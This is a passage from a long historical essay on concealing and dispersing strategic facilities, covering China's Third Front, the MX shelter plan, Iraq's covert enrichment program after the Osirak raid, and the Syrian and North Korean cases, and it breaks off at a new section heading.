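In the spring of 1964 the Chinese general staff reported that industry was dangerously concentrated. Fourteen large cities contained about 60% of the country's civilian machine-building and about half of its defense industry. Mao responded with the Third Front, a program to build arms factories, steelworks, power stations and railways in the mountains of the southwest and west. The "first front" was the exposed coast and the "second front" the provinces behind it. Naughton (1988), in *The Third Front*, describes the aim as a self-sufficient industrial base to serve as a reserve if China were drawn into war. The government treated the program as top secret for many years.

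Chinese planners required plants to be near mountains, dispersed and hidden. Lin Biao, the defense minister, also wanted the most important equipment put in caves. German planners had mostly treated dispersal and underground construction as alternatives, but the Chinese wanted all these protections at once and had to pay for them all.

The program took up a large share of China's resources. The targeted provinces received around 50% of national investment during the campaign, compared with 30% or less before and after it, according to *China's security fears and the Cold War economy* (Batson, 2020). The encyclopedia article *Third Front (China)* puts spending from 1964 to 1980 at 205 billion yuan, or 39% of national investment in basic industries and infrastructure. That percentage is lower than Batson's partly because it includes the years after 1971, when the campaign had become less urgent.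 Roughly 15 million workers took part.

Much of the extra cost came from geography. A mountain valley usually had no railway, power station or housing, so the state had to build these as well as the factory, often at the same time. Individual factories were also spread out. The Second Automobile Works at Shiyan, in Hubei province, had workshops in a string of valleys about 30 kilometers long, and trucks had to carry parts between them. German aircraft makers had faced the same problem, but they had started with one of the best railway networks in the world. Where China lacked machinery, it used large numbers of laborers to build the railways.

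By the usual estimate, which goes back to Naughton, Chinese industry by the late 1980s was producing 10% to 15% less each year than it would have without the Third Front. Naughton thought the program had done more economic harm than the upheavals of the Cultural Revolution. Any such estimate depends on what China would have built instead. This one assumes that the money would have earned better returns in established industrial areas, which is plausible, though politics was disrupting factories there too.

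Some of the plants succeeded. The steelworks at Panzhihua still operates, and Batson notes that official accounts now present the Third Front as the first of the Communist Party's campaigns to develop the poor interior. In the early 1980s a government review of nearly 2,000 plants and institutes judged about half of them successful and about 7% so badly located that they could not continue.

Nobody ever attacked the Third Front, so its protective value is unknown. Germany's dispersal reduced aircraft production by roughly as much as it saved from bombs. China paid for its dispersal for more than a decade, with no bombing losses for it to prevent. The decision wasn't necessarily a mistake, just as insuring a house that never burns down isn't, but it was very expensive for a poor country.

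### Project 816

The most extreme application of the rule about caves was Project 816, a plutonium plant with its reactor and reprocessing plant together inside a mountain near Fuling, in what is now Chongqing. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2010), a group of independent arms control experts, the government approved the project in 1966 and construction began in 1967. Some 60,000 soldiers dug out the mountain, and at least 70 people died, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The government called off the work in 1984, and the plant never produced any plutonium. Atlas Obscura's *816 Underground Nuclear Plant* says it was about 85% complete when work stopped.

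Accounts of the cancellation stress different causes. *China Historical Plutonium Production* attributes it to the delays of building underground, whereas Smithsonian Magazine cites the government's shift from defense to economic growth. The delays probably explain why that shift ended the project. A plant built in five years would have been running well before priorities changed, but this one was still under construction after 17 years. Mittelwerk had avoided most of this delay because the Germans moved into existing tunnels.

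China could also manage without Project 816. The reactor at Jiuquan had started up in October 1966, before digging began at Fuling, and China later ran another plutonium plant near Guangyuan in Sichuan. This redundancy would have helped the program survive bombing, and it let the government abandon Project 816 without giving up its plutonium.

The project stayed well hidden, at least from the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Former Chinese Nuclear Site Now a Tourist Attraction* reports that the government declassified the project's existence in 2002 or 2003 and opened the site to visitors in April 2010. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, which follows such plants closely, knew of only two Chinese plutonium sites until then. American intelligence may have known more.

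This is difficult to reconcile with the earlier leak formula. If each of the 60,000 soldiers had served for only one year, understood what they were building and had a one in 10,000 chance of giving it away, the chance of at least one leak would have been 99.8%. Perhaps very few of the soldiers knew the purpose of the tunnels. People in Mao's China also had much stronger reasons to keep quiet than the Americans in Grimes's three cases, and hardly any contact with foreigners. A leak that reached a foreign intelligence service also might not have become public. The formula's *p* depends on the kind of state keeping the secret, so estimates from American scandals may be a poor guide to a closed dictatorship.

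### Two hundred missiles and 4,600 shelters

In the 1970s the United States needed to protect weapons it already had. Its land-based missiles stood in concrete silos at locations the Soviet Union knew, and Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy them. The Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) dates the search for a better basing method to the mid-1960s. In 1979 the Carter administration chose a plan for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Air Force would move 200 of them secretly among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah.

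The fullest public analysis of the plan is the Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), which the agency wrote to advise Congress. Each of the 200 missiles would have its own cluster of 23 shelters, about a mile apart, with decoys in the other 22. The shelters would be in plain view, but a giant truck would move the missile and decoys among them so that an observer could not tell which shelter held the missile.

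The shelters only had to be strong enough, and far enough apart, that one warhead could not destroy two of them. This made them much cheaper than silos, but nearly any warhead that arrived would destroy its target. In its examples, the Office of Technology Assessment gave each attacking warhead an 85% chance of destroying its target. Most of the remaining 15% represents missiles that fail to work.

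With *M* missiles hidden at random among *S* shelters, and *W* warheads aimed at different shelters, the expected number of surviving missiles is

*M* × (1 − 0.85 × *W*/*S*).

If the Soviet Union fired 2,300 warheads at the 4,600 shelters, one to a shelter, without knowing which held missiles, it would destroy 85% of the shelters it targeted. That is 1,955 shelters, or 42.5% of the total. The 200 missiles are spread evenly among the shelters, so about 115 would survive. If the missiles' locations leaked, the Soviet Union could fire only 200 warheads, one at each missile, and about 30 missiles would survive. Without the leak, it would have to fire at all 4,600 shelters to do equally well.

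Leaks can also be partial. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the example of a sensor hidden by the road in the middle of a cluster, which could reveal to an enemy which half held the missile. The table uses the same 85% for several cases.

| What the attacker knows | Warheads fired | Missiles left out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,300 | 115 |
| Nothing | 4,600 | 30 |
| The locations of 20 missiles | 2,300 | 99 |
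| Which half of every cluster holds the missile | 2,300 | about 30 |
| All the locations | 200 | 30 |
| All the locations | 400 (two per missile) | 4 or 5 |

A small leak would therefore have done limited damage, as the Office of Technology Assessment also concluded, but a way to find the missile in every cluster would have been disastrous. Secrecy would have forced an attacker to use 23 times as many warheads, and without it the 4,400 empty shelters would have been useless.

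The comparison looks even worse in terms of warheads. In the blind attack, 2,300 Soviet warheads destroy 85 missiles carrying 850 American ones. After a complete leak, 200 Soviet warheads destroy 1,700. Because each American missile carried ten warheads, the Soviets stood to gain a great deal by learning which shelters held them.

### How the secret could fail

The Air Force called the task of hiding which shelters held missiles "preservation of location uncertainty". The Office of Technology Assessment considered this equivalent to a new technology, because a missile differs from a decoy in dozens of ways that instruments might detect. These signatures include heat, sound, magnetism, radiation and the shaking of the ground under a loaded truck. The decoys had to imitate them closely enough to fool an observer, and a single missed signature could put the whole force at risk. Crews could also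 give away the secret, so they had to go through the same motions for the same length of time at every shelter and reveal nothing through their behavior or conversation.

A trace that revealed a missile's location was more dangerous the farther away it could be detected. Soviet agents would have needed thousands of hidden sensors to exploit a trace detectable only near a shelter, and security patrols would probably have found some of the sensors. A trace visible from a satellite would have exposed every missile without agents on the ground. The missiles were most vulnerable while moving, because the public could use the land around the shelters and the Air Force could not close all the roads. *The MX Weapon System*, by Congress's auditing agency, the GAO, noted that the Air Force was considering further protective measures that might restrict public access.

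Arms control also complicated the design, because the Soviet Union had to be able to count the missiles without learning where they were. The plan therefore included openings in the shelter roofs, which crews would uncover at certain times so that satellites could check for extra missiles. GAO thought some of these features were unnecessary.

The Office of Technology Assessment seems to have worried most that a failure of secrecy might go unnoticed. If the Soviet Union found a way to tell missiles from decoys, it would have every reason to keep quiet, and the United States might go on believing that its missiles were safe. When a bunker fails under bombing, its owner can at least see that the roof was too thin. On the other hand, the people running the system would constantly look for weaknesses and might find them before an enemy did. Soviet leaders would also have had to trust their method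 enough to risk a nuclear war on it. The agency found no physical reason why the secrecy had to fail, but it thought that nobody could judge whether it would hold until full-scale equipment had been tested, and that some doubt might remain even then.

A weapons program could copy only part of this scheme. The Air Force could build 23 identical shelters for each missile because a shelter is little more than a concrete garage, and it could move the missile if anyone suspected its position. An enrichment plant stays in one place, and a convincing decoy would need its own power supply, staff and deliveries, and would cost a good part of what a real second plant would.

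### Why the plan was dropped

The plan's other weakness was that it depended on having more shelters than the Soviet Union had warheads to spare. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that, if the trends of the 1970s continued, 6,000 to 7,000 warheads could be available for the attack by 1990. With 7,000 warheads aimed at 4,600 shelters, the Soviet Union could hit every shelter once and about half of them twice, leaving about 17 missiles even if their locations stayed completely secret. To be sure of keeping 100 missiles, the United States would need 360 missiles in 8,250 shelters by 1990, and 550 missiles in 12,500 shelters by 1995.

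| Shelters | Missiles | Cost, including ten years of operation (1980 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,600 | 200 | $43.5 billion |
| 8,250 | 360 | $62.4 billion |
| 12,500 | 550 | $82.6 billion |

Construction took so long that the government would have to choose the larger system by about 1983, before it had good evidence of what the Soviet Union was building. A fast American program might have persuaded the Soviet Union that the race was pointless, while a slow one might have encouraged it to build more warheads and stay ahead. Missile defenses could have forced the attacker to send two warheads to each shelter, but the defenses would also have had to be hidden among the shelters. Deploying them would have meant changing or leaving the 1972 treaty that limited them.

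People in Nevada and Utah also objected strongly. Construction could have brought as many as 250,000 people into thinly populated country and ruined thousands of square miles of rangeland. In May 1981 the leaders of the Mormon Church, which was very influential in Utah, came out against the plan. The Reagan administration had already begun to reconsider it. In March Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had set up the Townes Panel to review the alternatives, according to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*.

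President Reagan cancelled the shelters in October 1981, saying that the Soviet Union could build missiles faster than the United States could build shelters, and just as cheaply. Local opposition, including from Republican senators who were close to him, made the decision easier. The program ended before the Air Force could test the secrecy at full scale, so nobody had shown that it would fail. From 1986 the Air Force put 50 MX missiles into existing silos in Wyoming, whose locations the Soviet Union already knew.

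## Iraq after the bombing of Osirak, 1981–1991

Iraq's largest nuclear reactor, which the French called Osirak, was as easy to locate as the MX silos and much easier to destroy. French engineers were building it above ground at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Center, about ten miles southeast of Baghdad, and nobody had tried to keep the purchase secret. Iraq had no other reactor of its size, so an attacker needed to hit only one building.

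Iranian jets attacked the center in September 1980, at the start of the Iran–Iraq War, but hit only secondary buildings, according to a CIA report cited in Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had ever run. The target was more than 600 miles away, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*. The bombs killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and no Israelis died.

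### A secret program

In a paper of August 17, 1981, ten weeks after the raid, State Department analysts wrote that it had temporarily set Iraq back by limiting its access to material and technical help. They added that it might also have increased Iraq's interest in getting a weapon (quoted in The Independent, *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor*, 2021).

Saddam Hussein's first moves fit the second half of that assessment. The political scientist Dan Reiter reconstructs them in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, largely from the memoirs of Iraqi scientists. Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, had been in prison since 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. Saddam brought him back in September 1981, told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel, and set him to work on a bomb program, which he eventually ran.

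Iraq had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. Jafar persuaded Saddam not to withdraw, arguing that leaving would look like a confession and that it was better to "stay inside and learn how to deceive them". Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins, and many foreigners took this as a sign that Iraq's nuclear ambitions were over.

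The scientists also switched from plutonium to enriched uranium. Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay for a new reactor, but France declined to build one. American investigators who studied Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion concluded that losing Osirak and failing to replace it had compelled Iraq to pursue secret enrichment by the mid-1980s. Lewis (2005), in *Osirak Revisited*, quotes this finding but notes that the Iraqi scientists dated the effort to the days just after the raid. Both dates may be right, since a decision made in 1981 could easily have taken several years to become a working program.

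Jafar's group concentrated on electromagnetic separation, a method the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge. Machines turn uranium into a beam of charged particles and bend it with a magnet. Uranium-235 is slightly lighter than the rest of the uranium, so it follows a tighter curve and lands in a different place. The method takes huge magnets and a great deal of electricity to produce very little, and the United States had largely given it up soon after the war. Foreign analysts therefore weren't looking for it, which made it in one respect a good choice for a secret program.

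The main plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Iraq was also building a near-copy at Ash Sharqat, much farther north, and the IAEA Bulletin (1992) carried an aerial photograph of the unfinished complex. A second plant would have given Iraq redundancy, but the two shared a design and depended on the same kinds of very large magnets, so anyone who worked out what Tarmiya was for would know what to look for at Ash Sharqat.

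Both were surface complexes. Iraq relied far more on secrecy and dispersal than on burying its facilities, and writers who say the raid drove the program underground, as they often do, mostly mean it figuratively. According to Reiter, the KGB advised the Iraqis on how to disguise and scatter their factories and design buildings that they could restore quickly after an attack.

The program also grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterward, according to Reiter. He took these figures from Jafar and from Khidhir Hamza, another physicist in the program. Several people have questioned Hamza's reliability, and Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who oversaw the weapons programs, called him a professional liar. Hamza also gave a higher figure, 12,000 scientists and technicians within six years of the raid, according to History News Network's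 *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*. The exact numbers are doubtful, but nobody seriously disputes that the program grew enormously.

If the staff rose steadily from 400 to 7,000 over nine years, and each person had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak was about 96% under the earlier leak formula. Some information probably did leak, since foreign governments suspected that Saddam wanted a bomb, but people can reveal that a program exists without knowing where most of it is.

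### What secrecy cost

Saddam wanted his scientists to try several enrichment methods at once, as the Manhattan Project had done. While Jafar's group built magnets, another group, led by the engineer Mahdi Obeidi, worked on gaseous diffusion, which China had used at Lanzhou, and later on centrifuges. The IAEA found that Iraq had also developed a chemical process to supply its electromagnetic plants with partly enriched uranium. Groves had also fed partly enriched uranium to the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge in 1944, but he had far more people and industry than Iraq, which had a few thousand specialists and was at war with Iran until 1988.

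The different parts of the program competed for resources. In 1985 Iraq began planning a secret plutonium reactor, Project 182, which was to reuse pumps and generators from the wreck of Osirak. The project never got beyond theoretical studies, and Iraq dropped it in 1988, apparently because electromagnetic separation was absorbing the resources.

Fields describes progress between 1981 and 1987 as fitful, with scientific and organizational problems. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), a history of the program by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on Iraqi sources, including interviews with Jafar and other scientists, and refers to the program's "gross inefficiencies". It is unclear how much of this came from secrecy. In a 2004 defense of the raid, Jeremy Tamsett argued that splitting the work among hidden sites had strained coordination and slowed the scientists. Reiter objects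 that Tamsett gives no specific examples, and that Saddam's government had also kept its scientists apart before 1981. The program had also been badly run when it was still in the open. According to the Arms Control Association, Braut-Hegghammer found it in a state of "drift" just before the raid, without consistent political direction or basic organizational resources.

Iraq lost its open partnership with France, which had been supplying a complete reactor, its fuel and the technicians to run it, but it could still buy equipment abroad. Reiter lists instruments from Japan and West Germany, an electromagnetic plant built by Yugoslavs and, most important, West German centrifuge technology. These purchases helped a great deal, but Iraqi engineers had to make the parts work together, which French engineers would have done at Osirak.

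By August 1990, nine years after the raid, Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more and plans for 1,000. Jafar thought the 1,000 centrifuges would be ready in 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would also have enough material for one bomb. David Albright, a former inspector, estimated that centrifuges and electromagnetic separation together would have produced enough for two bombs by 1995 and, by 1997, enough for three more each year. Tarmiya had not yet reached full capacity, but Iraq could make roughly enough uranium feed to supply it at that level, according to a 1991 inspection report.

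Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Iraq stood "on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability" a decade after the raid. Iraq was still three to five years from producing its own bomb material and had not finished designing the bomb, so the description is fair only if "threshold" is read broadly.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq tried to get a bomb faster. It planned to seize the highly enriched reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied, which IAEA inspectors had been checking regularly, and turn it into a single weapon. Some UN inspectors thought this could have worked by mid-1991. Reiter thinks it would have taken longer, because the scientists still had several technical problems to solve. In either case, Iraq's fastest route to a bomb depended on fuel it had held openly, even though it had spent billions of dollars on secret plants.

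### The air campaign of 1991

An American-led coalition began bombing Iraq on January 17, 1991. The day before, its target list had only two nuclear sites, the research center at Tuwaitha and a uranium mine at Al Qaim. Inspectors eventually found more than 20, including 16 "main facilities", according to the Federation of American Scientists.

By the end of February, the coalition's list had grown to eight nuclear targets, and analysts in Washington judged that bombing had destroyed five, damaged two and left one working. By the end of October, inspectors had identified 21 nuclear sites. The coalition had therefore known of roughly 10% of them when the bombing started and at most 38% after six weeks of searching from the air.

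These percentages are a rough guide to *q*, the chance that an attacker finds a site. They count a warehouse and an enrichment plant equally, which could be misleading if the coalition had found all the important sites, but two of those, Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, were not on the first list of nuclear targets.

Iraq's disguises had uneven results and gave little protection when the enemy mistook a site for something else worth bombing. Coalition aircraft never attacked Furat, where Iraq was preparing to make centrifuges, because planners thought it was an ordinary industrial plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991). Planners also did not learn Ash Sharqat's true purpose until very late in the war, but they had it bombed because they suspected that it made missiles.

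Once the coalition began bombing, the Iraqis also carried nuclear fuel and important machinery out of buildings at Tuwaitha and elsewhere and left them in nearby fields. A reactor or an enrichment plant can't be moved quickly, but much of the important material and equipment inside it can. Iraq also kept nuclear material and equipment in warehouses and burial sites, none of which the coalition bombed, according to Health.mil's *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination*.

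The 1991 bombing did real damage, including at Tuwaitha and Tarmiya. But Iraq still had its scientists, most of its documents, a great deal of equipment and its Soviet reactor fuel. Inspectors later shipped 78 unused fuel assemblies back to the Soviet Union, 68 of them enriched to 80%, according to another inspection report in the United Nations collection. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (September 1991) listed centrifuge machine tools among the equipment that inspectors had heard about but not yet found. The Iraqis had removed the tools from buildings to keep them from the inspectors.

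Coalition planners overestimated how much of Iraq's weapons programs they had destroyed. GAO reported in 1997 that during the war they counted 21 nuclear, biological and chemical weapons sites and judged 16 of them destroyed. Iraq turned out to have 21 nuclear sites alone. Analysts could see what bombs had done to the buildings on their list, but they could not account for sites they didn't know about. When the Allies bombed German aircraft plants in the Second World War, they more often misjudged what survived inside the buildings they hit.

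Inspectors did most of the dismantling of the program. The ceasefire terms required Iraq to let them in, though Iraqi officials obstructed them from the start. With help from a defector, they discovered the electromagnetic program in the summer of 1991. They then demolished buildings and equipment at Tuwaitha, Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, and at the sites where Iraq had been developing the bomb itself, according to FAS.

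Uncovering Iraq's program took years of inspections. Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, in *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), counted 34 IAEA teams and 573 inspections between May 1991 and July 1997. Yet the IAEA learned of Iraq's shortcut with reactor fuel only in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel defected. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents and enough carbon fiber for over 1,000 centrifuges, according to exportcontrols.info. Pilots had little chance of finding in six weeks what inspectors on the ground had missed for four years.

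### Did the raid on Osirak buy time?

After 1991, many American officials thanked Israel for the raid, including Dick Cheney, who had been defense secretary during the Gulf War. They believed that without the raid the coalition would have faced a nuclear-armed Iraq. For that to be true, Iraq would have had to make enough plutonium at Osirak, hide the work from inspectors and design a working bomb within about ten years.

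Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made vary widely. Reiter collects most of the figures below and puts the minimum for a very advanced bomb at 5 kilograms. A first Iraqi bomb would probably have needed more.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| French officials | 4 kg | 15 months |
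| Israeli officials | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | about 10 weeks |

Osirak was a research reactor of a type poorly suited to making plutonium. Iraq had first asked France for another kind, which could have made enough for five to eight bombs a year, but France refused. The low estimates therefore seem more plausible than Tamsett's, but even by the CIA's estimate, Iraq could have made enough plutonium for a bomb by the late 1980s if nobody had interfered.

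Reiter thinks that somebody would have noticed if Iraq had used Osirak to make plutonium for a bomb. French technicians were to work at the reactor until 1989 and file daily reports, in addition to the IAEA's visits. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used up extra fuel, which France could have stopped supplying. By the late 1970s the French were already trying to switch Iraq to a less enriched fuel that was worse for making plutonium.

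Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq could have kept inspectors out. It did so for a few months after the Iranian attack in 1980, though some French technicians stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. The history of the secret program makes this objection stronger than it was in 1981. Iraq did nearly all its chemical enrichment work at Tuwaitha, according to the IAEA, and the inspectors who visited the center to check the reactor fuel did not discover it. Still, working secretly in a building that inspectors never enter is much easier than misusing a reactor with foreign technicians beside it, so Reiter is probably right about Osirak itself.

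Reiter's argument about bomb design is stronger. Iraqi scientists had not solved several important design problems by 1991, and they would have faced most of the same problems with plutonium. Hamza claimed that Iraq would have had a bomb by 1990 without the raid, but Reiter points out that this assumes a few hundred scientists would have made faster progress than several thousand did.

The claim that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder route has much better support. Braut-Hegghammer, who is critical of the raid's long-term effects, agrees that it left Iraq with a more difficult and time-consuming way to make a bomb. Iraq worked on several methods for years in the 1980s and produced very little enriched uranium. But the raid gained time only if the easier route, through Osirak, would have led to a bomb, and it may well not have.

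The evidence that the raid deepened Saddam's commitment rests largely on timing. He released Jafar three months later, and the scientists consistently dated the secret program to the raid. Their accounts call for some caution because most of the scientists published after the 2003 invasion, when they had reason to present their work as a response to Israeli aggression. Saddam had also spoken publicly in 1975 of the French reactors as a step toward an Arab atomic bomb.

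Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about what the raid changed. Reiter argues that it expanded an existing weapons program, while Braut-Hegghammer concludes that it triggered a covert weapons program where none had existed. Reiter reports that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, but his source is Hamza. If the order was real, Braut-Hegghammer's conclusion goes too far, although the order led to so little organized work that it barely amounted to a program.

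The war with Iran makes it harder to isolate the effect of the raid. The war lasted until 1988, threatened Saddam's survival and gave him a strong reason, apart from the raid, to want a bomb. He might have started a secret enrichment program in the mid-1980s even if Osirak had survived, especially once he found that he could not make plutonium there unnoticed. In that case, the raid mainly brought the program forward by a few years. If he would instead have let the nuclear effort continue without a clear direction, the raid provoked the weapons program that Israel feared. Documents and interviews cannot establish which he would have done.

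The 1990 invasion of Kuwait also makes it hard to judge the raid by its outcome. Fields thinks Iraq could very possibly have had a nuclear weapon by the mid-to-late 1990s if Saddam had stayed out of Kuwait. The raid looks far more successful because he invaded, lost the war and had to admit inspectors, but Israel did not know in 1981 that any of this would happen.

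## Syria, North Korea and Iran: disguised buildings and buried plants, 1991–2024

Before the 1991 war stopped Iraq's program, its engineers had tested the gas centrifuge, which is much less conspicuous than the magnets at Tarmiya. North Korea and Iran later built centrifuge plants. Syria built a reactor, which is harder to hide, and disguised the building around it.

### Why centrifuge plants are small

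A gas centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that spins uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier uranium-238 moves toward the wall, so the gas nearer the center contains a slightly higher share of uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many of them in stages, each of which enriches it a bit further.

China's gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou needed thousands of stages because each one separated uranium-235 from uranium-238 only slightly. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) compares diffusion with centrifuges by their separation factor, which is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched gas divided by the same ratio in the waste. The factor is at most 1.004 for a diffusion stage and typically 1.2 to 1.5 for a centrifuge. Even early centrifuges can produce bomb-grade uranium in 30 to 40 stages.

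A diffusion plant also uses far more power than a centrifuge plant, about 10,000 watts per square meter compared with about 160, which is roughly what a restaurant uses. Infrared cameras can't pick out a building that gives off so little heat, and from outside it can look like any other industrial building. A centrifuge plant's pipes run mostly below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas leaks out, and Wood and colleagues think nobody could detect the traces more than a few kilometers away. Inspectors sampling the air would therefore need to know roughly where the plant was before they could find it.

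In *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Milan (2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, on how far enrichment technology had advanced since the Second World War. America's wartime enrichment had used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a centrifuge plant that could make one bomb's worth of uranium a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it.

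A staff this small also reduces the risk of leaks. At the earlier rate of one in 10,000 per person per year, 50 people have about a 0.5% chance of a leak each year, compared with about 50% for the 7,000 people in Iraq's program. But Kemp's few dozen technicians don't include the people who supply the uranium, guard the plant or design the bomb.

### Kemp's argument and the objections to it

Kemp, who had advised the State Department on nonproliferation, studied the history of 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical resources and staff, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). He thinks technology stopped being a serious barrier in the 1970s and 1980s. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) concludes that nearly any state could build a basic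 centrifuge without foreign help and that detecting a secret program would be "enormously difficult". He therefore thinks governments should worry less about controlling exports and more about why states want the bomb.

Kemp himself raises some of the best objections. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that a state still has to know how to run a research program, which Libya and possibly Iraq did not. Iraq's centrifuge effort began in 1987 and floundered until several German engineers helped. In MIT News' *Explained*, he said that enriching uranium for a bomb takes people and time, so ordinary intelligence work has some chance of discovering it. He credited intelligence services, rather than IAEA inspectors, with the most important insights into Iran's program.

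A centrifuge plant also needs a supply of uranium gas. *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* (Kemp, 2008) proposed looking for the plants that make the gas, because tiny particles from their leaks might be easier to detect than anything from the centrifuges. A secret program would need both sites, so finding the gas plant could lead an attacker to the centrifuges. But a later review, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), found that nobody had deployed a robust detection system, partly because of the cost and the possibility that simple countermeasures might defeat it.

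Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control analyst, is more hopeful about public information. Satellite photographs are now widely available, and collecting and searching other data has become far cheaper. These tools work best on things visible outdoors, such as a new tunnel entrance or a pipeline. They are less useful for finding a few hundred machines in an existing warehouse, the case Kemp worries about most.

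### Syria's reactor at Al Kibar

A reactor is hard to hide because it gives off a lot of heat, needs cooling water and can leak radioactive gases. Syria still began building one around 2001, with North Korean help, near the Euphrates in its eastern desert. American officials described the reactor to reporters in April 2008 (*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*).

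The building stood in a canyon behind an earth mound. Syria added thin outer walls and a false roof, which hid how closely its shape resembled that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The building had no power lines, and its cooling system was not obvious because pipes carried water from the river to an underground tank.

Syria also put no conspicuous air defenses around the building. Antiaircraft positions are easy to spot on satellite images, as Thomas Saether, a Norwegian security analyst, points out in *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility* (The National Interest). Syria minimized the chance of discovery and accepted that an attacker who found the reactor would almost certainly destroy it.

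The disguise worked quite well against satellites. By 2003 American analysts thought North Korea's dealings with Syria were probably nuclear, but did not know where the work was. In 2005 they received indications of a project in the Dayr az Zawr region, searched satellite photographs and found a large building. Its exterior was already complete, and older photographs showed the same featureless box, so the analysts could not tell what it was for.

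In the spring of 2007 they obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building and some before its outer walls went up. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts to the satellite images. The officials would not say where the photographs came from. According to Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013), the head of the Mossad, Meir Dagan, went to the White House that April to reveal the reactor, which suggests that Israel had at least some of the evidence first. As at Los Alamos, the secret leaked through someone with access to the inside, or at least to pictures of it.

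By early August Syria had finished the pipeline and pump house, and the Americans could see nothing else it had to build before starting the reactor. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor early on September 6, before Syria had loaded any fuel. As far as is publicly known, Syria had no backup reactor.

A site's chance of survival depends partly on which of its enemies finds it. The United States and Israel had drawn different conclusions from much the same evidence. American officials were highly confident that the building was a reactor, but had low confidence that it was for weapons, because they had found no reprocessing plant and no work on bomb design. They had considered diplomacy backed by the threat of force. According to Brookings, Israel had wanted the United States to bomb the reactor, but President Bush was constrained by intelligence agencies whose reputation had been badly damaged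 over Iraq. Israel considered the reactor a threat to its existence and acted alone.

Secrecy may also have made the attack safer for Israel. A government can ignore an attack on a secret reactor much more easily than one on a declared site, because it would be awkward to go to war over a reactor it denies having. Syria denied that it had lost a reactor, demolished what remained on October 10 and put up another building in its place. President Bashar al-Assad called the place "a military site under construction", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. The American officials said they had kept quiet for months because publicity might have pushed Syria to retaliate.

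### North Korea's empty tunnels

North Korea could not hide its own reactor at Yongbyon, which the United States had been watching by satellite since the 1980s. The Clinton administration considered bombing the complex in 1994. Its planners thought they could destroy the reactor, which was above ground, but the fear of a war in which North Korean artillery would shell Seoul deterred an attack. That October North Korea agreed to freeze the work at Yongbyon in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors.

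After North Korea froze its known complex, the United States turned its attention to what the country might be doing elsewhere. In 1998 newspapers reported that intelligence agencies had noticed a large excavation at Kumchang-ri, about 25 miles from Yongbyon, and suspected a second reactor or a reprocessing plant. North Korea at first demanded $300 million to let Americans look inside. In March 1999 it agreed to admit them. The United States promised more food aid around the same time but denied that this was a payment.

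An American team visited in May 1999 and found a large, unfinished network of empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant and that its layout did not suit either. Americans returned a year later and found the tunnels still empty. North Korea has never convincingly explained what they were for. It might have dropped a plan for the site once the suspicion became public, but the inspectors found no evidence of one.

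The Americans had noticed the digging but drawn the wrong conclusion about what they would find. North Korea's centrifuges caused no such alarm. By 2002 there were reports that North Korea was developing them with help from A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold centrifuge designs on the black market, but no evidence of a plant had emerged by mid-2008, according to Wood and colleagues. The plant remained hidden until the government showed it to a Stanford professor in 2010, according to Decision Sciences' *Monitoring nuclear weapons*. This is probably the strongest case for Kemp's argument, though it comes from an unusually closed country.

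### How intelligence services look for tunnels

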